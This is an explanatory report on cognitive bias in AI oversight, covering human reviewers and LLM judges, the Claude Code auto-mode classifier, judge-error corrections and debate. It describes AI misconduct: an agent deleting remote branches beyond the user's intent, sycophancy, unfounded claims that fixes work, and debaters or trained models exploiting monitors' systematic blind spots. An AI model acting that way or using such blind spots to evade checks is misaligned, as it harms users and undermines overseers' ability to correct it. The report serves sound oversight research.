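# Cognitive bias in AI oversight: how it is detected and whether structured decision procedures reduce it

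## Overseers, their judgements and the biases that distort them

AI oversight means checking what an artificial intelligence system produces or does, and stopping or correcting it where necessary. People used to do nearly all of this checking. For example, a contractor graded a chatbot's answers, or a programmer read a command before running it. Now other AI systems do much of the work. These are usually large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue or answer the text they receive. An LLM that grades, compares or approves outputs is called an LLM judge, or autograder. This report uses "overseer" for both people and models, and "safety judgement" for the verdict either one gives, such as "safe", "7 out of 10 for risk" or "approve".

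Human and LLM overseers both make systematic errors as well as random ones. Psychologists have catalogued systematic errors in human judgement, called cognitive biases, for more than fifty years, and computer scientists have more recently begun to do the same for LLM judges. A systematic error does more damage than its size suggests, because one judge may assess millions of outputs and err in the same direction on all of them.

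### From an output to a verdict

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful example because either a person or a model can approve its actions. The user types a request, and the agent writes and runs commands to carry it out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

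Before that command runs, the program checks it against fixed rules. These allow actions that only read files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. A deletion on a remote server fits neither rule, so it needs a separate judgement. In manual mode, the program pauses and asks the user to approve or refuse the command. In auto mode, an LLM judge decides instead. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is "block", it reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning before giving a final verdict. A refusal goes back to the agent, which usually tries something safer. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program brings the user back in to decide.

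Other oversight happens before a model's release, on simulated conversations. In Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, an "auditor" model puts the model under test through invented scenarios. LLM judges then score each transcript on several safety dimensions, and the most worrying transcripts go to people, so a bias in the judges affects which transcripts people read. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic has used Petri in every Claude model's alignment assessment, which checks for tendencies such as deception.

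### Bias and noise

Suppose five reviewers score one such transcript for risk, from 0 to 10, and a full investigation has already found that the correct score is 7. A correct answer established independently of the judgement being tested is called the ground truth. The reviewers give 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so their average is exactly right even though they disagree widely. Unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case is called noise. Five other reviewers give 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. Anyone who did not know the correct score would probably trust the second group more, but its average is 5, which is two points too low.

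The usual way to put a number on this is the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the correct score, which splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

For the scattered panel that comes to 0 + 2 = 2, and for the tight panel 4 + 0.4 = 4.4, more than twice as much. Averaging over more reviewers reduces only the variance, which shrinks in proportion to their number if they judge independently. The two-point shortfall remains however many reviewers are added. A single transcript cannot establish a bias, since the tight panel might have misread just that one. Bias is error in the same direction across cases, so one would look for the same shortfall on many transcripts.

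Agreement among reviewers is thus evidence of low noise but tells us very little about bias. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) apply this point in *Bias in the Loop* to annotators who correct labels suggested by an AI system. The annotators all see the same suggestion, so they may agree because they have all accepted the same mistake. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found more systematic errors in this kind of workflow and more random errors when people labelled unaided. If that holds generally, showing reviewers an AI suggestion can reduce noise but increase bias, and the panel can look better because its members agree more.

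### How people misjudge

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. For example, a reviewer might pass a transcript because an automatic filter labelled it "low risk", even though the log records a deleted database. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute the bias partly to a preference for mental shortcuts. They cite an experiment in which Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI-suggested figures from company reports. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. It is less clear how far this applies to professionals. Of the experiments collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four all used domain experts on tasks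 that fitted their work, while several of the nine paid online workers to make predictions in which they had no stake.

Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. An evaluator who is convinced that a model is honest reads a false statement in its transcript as a mistake, but would read the same statement from a model with a bad reputation as a lie.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first number or answer one sees. For example, a reviewer who would have scored a transcript 7 unaided gives it a 4 after seeing a draft score of 3. If the draft score came from an AI system, this looks the same as automation bias. Telling the two apart requires an experiment, such as one in which half the reviewers are told that a colleague wrote the score.

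People who check a long run of harmless items get worse at noticing the rare harmful one. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one such command, so the two rates come from different people and do not show how any one person's attention changed. The testers were also not working on their own code, which they might have guarded better.

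### How LLM judges misjudge

An LLM judge usually either scores a single answer or picks the better of two. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve biases that can affect these verdicts. The following matter most for oversight.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt. For example, a judge comparing two incident reports picks whichever comes first, so swapping them changes its choice. Length bias, which Ye and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better, so a padded safety analysis beats a short, correct one. Authority bias is a preference for answers that appear expert. Ye and colleagues tested for it by adding an invented book reference to the weaker of two answers, which should not affect the judge's choice.

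Style bias is bias for or against an answer's tone and manner. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the judges tested were biased against answers containing phrases that express how sure the writer is, and more strongly against phrases of doubt such as "I am unsure". This matters for safety because a developer who trained a model on such verdicts would reward it for hiding its doubts. The bias was weaker in larger models, and the judges tested are now old.

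Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by related models more than the text's quality warrants. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, cite work in which LLMs rated their own outputs above those of other models although human annotators found the texts equally good. This would matter in oversight wherever a company has one of its models grade another. Self-attribution bias is a narrower tendency to rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own. The typical case is a coding agent that writes a change and must then judge, in the same conversation, whether it is safe.

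Researchers detect most of these biases with a perturbation test, which alters one feature that should not matter and measures how much the verdict changes. Ye and colleagues report the share of verdicts that stay the same after the alteration (the robustness rate) and, as a baseline, the share that stay the same when the judge is rerun on unchanged input (the consistency rate). The baseline separates bias from noise. If a judge reverses 5% of its verdicts on a rerun and 20% after one answer is lengthened, the added length can account for roughly 15 of those 20 percentage points.

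### Slanted outputs

The material under review can also be biased. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to produce what the user appears to want or believe. For example, a developer who asks, "This script is safe to run on the live server, isn't it?" may get a yes that a neutral question would not have produced. Unwarranted confidence means sounding more certain than the evidence justifies, as when a coding agent reports that a fix works without having run the tests. Both make the overseer's task harder, and they can combine with the overseer's own biases. For instance, a sycophantic answer gives a person with confirmation bias the evidence they were looking for.

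### Whether the word "cognitive" fits

Marin-Llobet and colleagues readily apply the vocabulary of human psychology to models. They write that LLMs show the same range of biases as humans on classic psychological tasks, often in exaggerated form. They also reject the idea that models only mirror their training text, citing an experiment in which LLMs developed biases towards invented social groups about which no text existed.

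Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an LLM does not judge. If they are right, it has no judgement for a bias to distort. An LLM draws each next word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, so its answer is a path through a graph of possible continuations. On their account, nothing in that procedure distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to the weighing of values, and describe a different process in the model at each stage.

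*CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for measuring cognitive bias in models, uses the term for behaviour that functionally resembles human bias and makes no claim about the underlying process. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models imitate the behaviour their training text describes, even where the text labels it as a bias, so psychology papers may themselves help to spread the errors they document. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn against dismissing a model's way of doing a task merely because people do it differently. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) analysed hundreds of thousands of articles and found that human-derived terms were common and becoming more so. They argue for looking beyond these terms.

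Most of the practical work can go on without settling this dispute. If a judge's verdict flips when two answers are swapped, researchers can measure the flip and try to remove it, whatever process inside the judge produces it. But the dispute does matter for remedies. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's may help because it makes them think for themselves, and there is no particular reason to expect the same steps to help an LLM. A remedy that has worked on people therefore needs to be tested separately on LLMs, and vice versa.

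### Measuring an overseer

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous items that the overseer flags, and specificity is the share of harmless items that it lets through. Both matter because an overseer that blocked everything would have perfect sensitivity but be useless. Anthropic published an evaluation of the Claude Code classifier in which the full system missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones, so its sensitivity was 83% and its specificity 99.6%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

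When dangerous actions are rare, most of the actions a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if its specificity is very high. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 100,000 actions the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so fewer than one block in five would be justified.

Where no ground truth exists, researchers often report how far a judge agrees with people instead. Raw agreement flatters. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a script that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

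κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each party approved at its own overall rate but decided independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the script that approves everything scores 0.

The study with 1,053 testers allows a full calculation, because Anthropic ran its classifier on the same dangerous commands:

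| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The two agreed on 137 + 110 = 247 commands, so observed agreement is p_o = 247/1,053 = 0.235. Both would block by chance with probability 0.890 × 0.136 and both would allow by chance with probability 0.110 × 0.864, so expected agreement is p_e = 0.216. Kappa is therefore 0.019/0.784, or about 0.02.

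Anyone who validated the classifier by its agreement with people would throw it away. Yet every one of these commands was dangerous, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. Nearly all of the disagreement consists of human mistakes, and a judge that copied the testers perfectly would have earned a kappa of 1 while letting 910 dangerous commands through. Agreement with people can stand in for accuracy only as far as the people are accurate themselves. (The study has a gap of its own. It contained no harmless commands for the classifier to block wrongly, so it does not measure specificity, and the company that ran it makes the classifier.)

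An overseer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the items it calls "90% likely to be safe" should be safe, and if only 75% are, it is overconfident by 15 points. Calibration does not guarantee usefulness, because an overseer that gave every item the average risk of the whole set would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell safer items from riskier ones.

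### Fixed checks before a verdict counts

"Structured decision validation" is not an established term. It can serve as a name for passing a judgement through fixed checks before it takes effect, and the literature on people and the literature on LLM judges offer much the same families of check:

- Fixed criteria: the overseer scores every case against the same rubric or checklist.
- Blinding: the overseer does not receive information that should not count, such as who wrote the answer.
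- Varied presentation: the same case goes in twice, for example with the two answers swapped, and the verdict stands only if it comes out the same.
- Cognitive forcing: an interface or rule makes a person think before accepting advice, most simply by recording their own answer first.
- Arguments for both sides: a person or model must make the best case for each verdict before the overseer chooses.
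- Independent second verdicts, including juries, in which a fixed rule combines the verdicts of several judges.
- Escalation: certain cases, such as those where judges disagree, go to a slower or more expert overseer.
- Cases with known answers: these reveal the overseer's error rates, which a formula can then use to correct its totals.

The Claude Code classifier combines several of them. It works from a fixed template with more than twenty default rules on what to block. It never receives the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve an action it should block. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its commands made the classifier worse at catching dangerous actions. The second stage cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it raised the share of real dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

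Evidence on whether such checks work comes from different kinds of study. Statistical theory sets limits on what combining or correcting verdicts can achieve. Laboratory tests alter a prompt, an answer or its supposed author and record whether an output or verdict changes. Trials apply a procedure to LLM judges and compare the results with known answers. Some experiments test people who receive AI advice, and others test people who use a protocol to judge a model. Much older trials come from hiring, forensics, intelligence and medicine. Other studies use records of everyday oversight, where the stakes are real but the ground truth is often missing. A procedure can succeed in one design and fail in another. For example, discarding every verdict that flips when the answers swap places removes the inconsistent verdicts, but it keeps those of a judge that prefers the wrong answer in both positions.

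## What theory says a structured procedure can correct

Averaging several verdicts is the simplest structured procedure and the easiest to analyse. As the two panels of five reviewers showed, it reduces scatter but not bias. But reviewers' errors are often not independent. For instance, a misleading log entry will mislead most of the people who read it. When errors are shared in this way, averaging removes less of the scatter.

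### Judges who make the same mistakes

Suppose that n judges score the same case, that each judge's random error has variance s², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of their summed scores then consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

If r is 0, the variance is s²/n. If r is 1, it is s², the same as for one judge, however many judges there are. For five judges with s = 1 and r = 0.5, the variance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the standard deviation is 0.77, against 0.45 for five independent judges. Adding more correlated judges helps very little, because the variance cannot fall below rs². At r = 0.5, five judges give the same variance as about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred give the same variance as just under two.

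A shared bias is a separate problem from correlated errors because it does not cancel, either in a single verdict or in a total over many cases. Correlated errors can be too high on one case and too low on the next, so they tend to cancel in the total, although not in any single verdict.

Voting works in much the same way. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that under Condorcet's jury theorem a majority vote turns weakly good judgements into strong ones and weakly bad judgements into worse ones. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, and with 101 such judges it is right 98% of the time. But suppose a shared bias makes each judge right only 40% of the time on one class of cases, such as dangerous plans written in a reassuring tone. On those cases, a majority of five is right 32% of the time,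 and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives some reason to expect high correlations among LLM judges. It argues that shared weights, data and training processes may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people, but r can only be measured in trials with actual juries.

### Correcting a total

Averaging needs no knowledge of the judges' errors. If those errors are known, one can do more. Say that an LLM judge flags some share of a model's outputs as dangerous. The flags are a mixture of dangerous outputs that it caught and harmless ones that it flagged wrongly:

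observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of a screening test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of outputs, the true rate of dangerous outputs is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 667 are dangerous, and the judge catches 533 of them. It also flags 467 harmless ones, for a total of 1,000 flags. The formula corrects the total but does not identify which 467 flags are wrong, so it is useful for reporting how often a model misbehaves but not for deciding whether to let a particular command run.

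The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to danger. As J approaches 0, the formula magnifies small errors in its inputs. When dangerous outputs are rare, small errors can distort the estimate even if J is high. If only one output in 1,000 is dangerous, the judge above flags 5.1% of outputs. Someone who believed its specificity was 0.96 would estimate that 1.4% of outputs are dangerous, fourteen times the true rate, while someone who believed it was 0.94 would get a negative estimate.

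### Estimating the error rates from a labelled sample

In practice nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate them from a calibration set, a small sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Their confidence interval combines uncertainty from this sample with uncertainty from the larger set that only the judge has graded. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers.

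Prediction-powered inference uses the same kind of sample differently. It takes the judge's rate over all the outputs and adds the average gap between human and machine verdicts in the labelled sample. A later version, PPI++, includes a weight λ for how much the judge's verdicts count:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the sample)

A poor judge receives a weight near zero, so the estimate falls back on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen formula has no such fallback.

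In the example above, suppose that people label 200 outputs drawn at random and the judge grades so many that its own sampling error is negligible. The 95% margin of error is then roughly ±4.3 percentage points with the Rogan-Gladen formula and ±2.7 with PPI++. Human labels alone give ±3.5, so using this fairly good judge with the Rogan-Gladen formula makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where human labels alone would have given a lower variance than any of the seven LLM judges they corrected. By their condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the correction can beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met their condition on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

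Lee and colleagues nonetheless prefer the older Rogan-Gladen formula, because it stays unbiased when the share of dangerous outputs differs between the labelled sample and the set under test. Developers have good reason to include a larger share of dangerous outputs in the labelled sample, since a random draw of 200 outputs would contain only about 13. If half the labelled outputs were dangerous, basic prediction-powered inference would estimate the true rate at 17.5% instead of 6.7%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 6.7%, as long as the judge's error rates were the same in both sets.

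### When the error rates change

The correction fails most easily when that proviso is not met. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient without anyone noticing, perhaps because its provider has updated it, and its sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.56. The true rate is still 6.7%, but the judge now flags 8.4% of outputs. Correcting that figure with the judge's old rates gives 4.5%, so the rate of dangerous outputs appears to have fallen by a third.

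The arithmetic is the same if one judge compares two models and is more lenient towards one of them, for example because it favours text from its own family. Two equally dangerous models would then get corrected rates of 6.7% and 4.5%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger error in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49).

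The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but made Gemma's lead three times too large. In mathematics, where the two models were nearly tied and J looked similar for both, the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind. Fiedler therefore treats J, and the difference in J between models, as warning signs and not as proof that a comparison is sound. Checking them requires labels for every model, so much of the labelling that a shared correction was meant to avoid has to be done anyway.

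Training a model can also change its judge's error rates while the judge stays the same. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of mistake and its judge catches 90 of them. Training against the judge's verdicts might remove 81 of those 90 and none of the 10 the judge misses. The judge catches only 9 of the 19 kinds that remain, so its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 47% (if all kinds are equally common). *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes this as optimisation pressure concentrating mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Error rates measured before training would then greatly understate the judge's error rates afterwards.

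A correction is also limited by the accuracy of its labels. Lee and colleagues define the true answer as the one that people give. If people miss half of the dangerous outputs, the corrected rate converges to half the true rate, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong number. In an extreme case, Anthropic's professional testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With labels that caught the same share of dangerous outputs and raised no false alarms, a true rate of 6.7% would be estimated as 0.9%. If the labellers see the judge's verdicts first and go along with them, the judge will also look more accurate than it is, and the correction will be too small.

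### Argument before a fallible judge

Calibrating a judge requires someone who can recognise the right answer, at least on a sample. For some work that developers may want to hand to AI systems, such as weeks of research, perhaps nobody can. Debate is a proposal for such cases. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won. Irving and Askell hypothesise that the most convincing play in such a debate results in true and useful answers.

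"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with an informal game between people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, a single pixel that each chose to reveal. The honest debater won most of the time by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could expose the lie. Longer debates would narrow the disagreement in the same way. Following up every argument and counter-argument would require far too many human judgments, so the debaters follow a single path and a person judges only the last sub-claim. If both debaters are good at predicting where other paths would lead, the result on one path is evidence about all of them.

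The outcome then depends on the person judging the last sub-claim correctly. That is easy with a pixel but harder with a sub-claim such as "this experiment had an adequate control group". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to train an AI research agent. Random errors by the judges should average out during training, since they reward honest and dishonest arguments equally, but systematic errors do not, because a debater can learn to exploit them.

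Even a rare bias can let a dishonest debater win. Suppose a judge reliably errs on 1% of sub-claims, and the debater can choose which of 300 sub-claims to contest. If the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that the judge gets at least one of the 300 wrong, and a skilled debater would look for it. The judge's average accuracy of 99% is therefore a poor predictor of who wins.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier because its effect depends on the judge. A judge who is biased but willing to reconsider may reach better verdicts than they could alone, since the honest debater can point out the bias. A judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and reject every explanation of why it misleads, in which case a debater's best strategy is to supply more of it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only above some threshold of judge ability, but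 they call this only an intuition and do not know which side of the threshold people are on.

### Proposed repairs to debate

Irving and Askell suggest improving the judges by selecting and training "superjudges", by analogy with the amateurs who proved unusually good at forecasting world events, and perhaps having them work in teams. They also suggest rephrasing questions in forms that people handle better and dropping questions that people answer badly. Dropping questions may be the most dependable option, but it requires knowing which ones people answer badly.

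Buhl and colleagues propose changing the rules of debate, for example by letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, develops a rule change for cases where nobody knows which questions people get wrong. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may overturn the human judge's answers on a small fraction ε of questions, say 1%. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win only with an argument that survived whichever 1% of answers Bob chose to overturn. So if people are wrong on no more than 1% of questions, her win cannot depend on their errors.

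The drawback is that Alice also loses some debates in which she is right. A commenter on the post observed that the questions relevant to any one claim may be a tiny fraction of all questions, in which case Bob could overturn every answer that mattered. The post also points out that the 1% depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, while trained debaters steer them towards strange questions that they almost always get wrong. Developers could measure ε on the questions that debates produce, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

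It is also unclear how to choose ε where no ground truth exists. Commenters on the post suggest putting more effort into some questions, such as by giving teams of experts more time, to see how often the ordinary answers were wrong. Another suggestion is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The resulting value would reflect how much caution the developer could apply while still making useful progress, rather than how often people err.

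Other recent work improves the debaters' incentives without changing the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses dishonest arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. One debater breaks the claim into sub-claims, the other assigns each a probability, and the final round relies on human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee, that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. If a claim is wrong, the opposing debater can efficiently find a flawed sub-claim and put it before the human judge. However, this does not help if the judge then approves the flawed sub-claim.

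### The numbers that theory leaves open

All of these results take the size of the errors as given. For five judges with s = 1, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.53 if r is 0.1 and 0.96 if r is 0.9. A jury may therefore reduce the spread of errors by nearly half or hardly at all, and r has to be measured to find out which. Debate theory also doesn't provide a safe level of human bias. Buhl and colleagues list how little systematic error would be "low enough" as an open problem.

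One proposal is to measure how well human judges perform in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, and, in other fields, to look for signs of known biases. But performance in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, and a search for known biases will miss unknown ones. In an easier kind of experiment, which needs no correct answer, researchers change something that should not affect the response and record whether the response changes.

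## Paired-prompt tests of bias in model outputs

A paired-prompt test is a perturbation test of a model's own answers, using two prompts that differ in one detail, such as the user's stated opinion, a stray number, the wording of a risk or the name of a company. For example, a developer might ask a coding assistant whether a script is safe to run on a live server, then ask again in a new conversation and add "I think it's fine". If the answers differ systematically over many pairs, the added opinion is affecting them. The developer doesn't need to know whether the scripts are safe, but without that knowledge the test measures only how much the answers change, not whether they are right.

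### Estimating the effect

A single pair proves very little, because the answer might have changed on a rerun anyway. Researchers therefore average over many pairs. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, use this estimate:

effect = (1/n) × Σ (Z with the detail − Z without it)

Here n is the number of pairs, and Z is 1 if the answer has the property of interest (such as "safe") and 0 if it does not.

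Suppose the developer has 200 scripts. The assistant calls 90 of them safe under the neutral question and 120 when the developer adds an opinion. With the opinion added, 36 answers changed from "unsafe" to "safe" and 6 changed the other way. The effect is (36 − 6)/200, or 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±6. With a different set of 200 scripts for each version, the margin would be nearly ±10, because differences between the scripts would add random variation. A few of the 36 answers would probably have changed anyway, so the test doesn't show which ones changed because of the opinion.

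Some researchers compare two opposite nudges and leave out the neutral question. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, score a model by a ratio:

S = log₁₀ (share answering A when nudged towards A / share answering A when nudged away from A)

S is 0 if the nudges make no difference and 1 if the model answers A ten times as often when the user leans towards it. The test covered six models, with 500 prompts from each of three datasets. On moral dilemmas from Reddit, S averaged 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to ratios of about 1.3 and 3.3.

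Such ratios need careful interpretation because a rise from 2% to 4% gets the same score as a rise from 40% to 80%. Also, if a model never answers A under one of the nudges, the score depends mostly on a tiny constant that Bhalla and Gligorić add to avoid dividing by zero. Their highest reported value, 5.97, must come from such a case, because with 500 prompts S cannot exceed 2.7 unless one of the shares is zero.

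### Agreeing with the user

Paired tests of sycophancy date back to two studies published in 2023. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and Sharma and colleagues looked for the same tendency in the free-form answers of five assistants. Newer measurements show a more complicated pattern.

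Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions with two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each model received a neutral question, a confident version ending in "right?" and a tentative one ending in "maybe?". Parikh asked about both options so that a model's preference for either one, or for the word "yes", would cancel out. The models could reply only yes or no. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers for three wordings of the question.

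| Wording of the neutral question | Neutral | "…, right?" | "…, maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

A user who seeks agreement by adding "right?" gets slightly less of it on average than one who simply asks. Newer models push back more against the "right?" wording than older ones do. Adding the tag raised agreement by 7 points in Claude 3 Haiku but lowered it by 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anyone who ran only this test might conclude that developers had eliminated sycophancy, or even overcorrected for it.

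But when the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. That wording reveals the user's preference at least as clearly as "right?" does, so a model that discounted leading questions should have resisted both. Parikh concludes that the newer models are reacting to the form of the question. If developers trained models against "right?" questions, the bias would appear to be gone on a test that used only that wording, even though other phrasings still swayed the same models. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) likewise criticises the common practice of summarising sycophancy as a single rate of flipped answers.

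The size of the effect also depends on the neutral question. Adding the tag lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of yes answers from 24% to 4% when the neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?" and from 59% to 8% when it was "Should I go with Luna?" Sycophancy scores measured against different neutral questions are therefore not comparable. The gap between "maybe?" and "right?" can be measured without a neutral question, and it was positive in nearly every model under all three wordings.

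These tests do not measure harm, because a choice of cat name has no correct answer. Xiao and Yu measured harm by inventing small fictional worlds with known answers and letting ten models search documents about them. In some trials, the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. Over 135 to 200 pairs per model, the suggestion lowered accuracy by 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but did not lower it for Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. With the suggestion, GPT-5.6 Sol's searches found evidence against it much less often. Haiku's searches found such evidence as often as without the suggestion, but its accuracy still fell.

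Instructing a model to avoid bias does not always work. Xiao and Yu found that instructions to seek counter-evidence could lead a model to open more counter-evidence and still answer less accurately. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" made some models more sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with a fixed sequence of steps in which the model works out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's score under the strongest nudges from 1.40 to 0.02, but it strengthened Claude Haiku 4.5's existing tendency to contradict users on those questions. The questions were contested ones from debate websites, so the tests cannot show whether the steps made any answer more accurate.

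### Stray numbers and the wording of risks

Psychologists measure anchoring by giving people a high or a low number before they estimate a quantity:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high number − median estimate after the low number) / (high number − low number)

An anchoring index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved as far as the numbers did. People score about 0.49. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports an index of exactly 0 for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, with 150 to 160 items in each condition. The model's estimates therefore followed the number only when it did not know the answer. Confidence may matter as well as knowledge. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models that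 were confident but wrong resisted anchors, while models with low confidence followed anchors even when the models were accurate.

A number in a prompt could affect oversight if, for example, the prompt asks a model to find the errors in a document and mentions how many there are. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested this with a misleadingly low count. The effect size, measured as the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, was 1.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is large, and at most 0.30 for Gemini 3.1. Despite the smaller effect, Gemini was still inaccurate, because it reported too few errors whatever count the prompt gave.

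Anchoring results also depend on how researchers set up the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) crossed nine models with different system prompts, anchor distances, ways of delivering the anchor, questions and rules for outliers. This produced 2,430 versions of nominally the same experiment, designed to demonstrate how such choices can lead to different conclusions.

Xiao and Yu use "anchoring" differently, to mean the influence of the first search result. Putting a document that supported the wrong answer first raised the rate at which Claude Opus 5 adopted that answer by 26 points, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol by 45.5 points. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten models. The two conditions differ in more than the need to search, but the contrast suggests that a test on a single prompt can miss biases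 that appear when a model chooses what to read.

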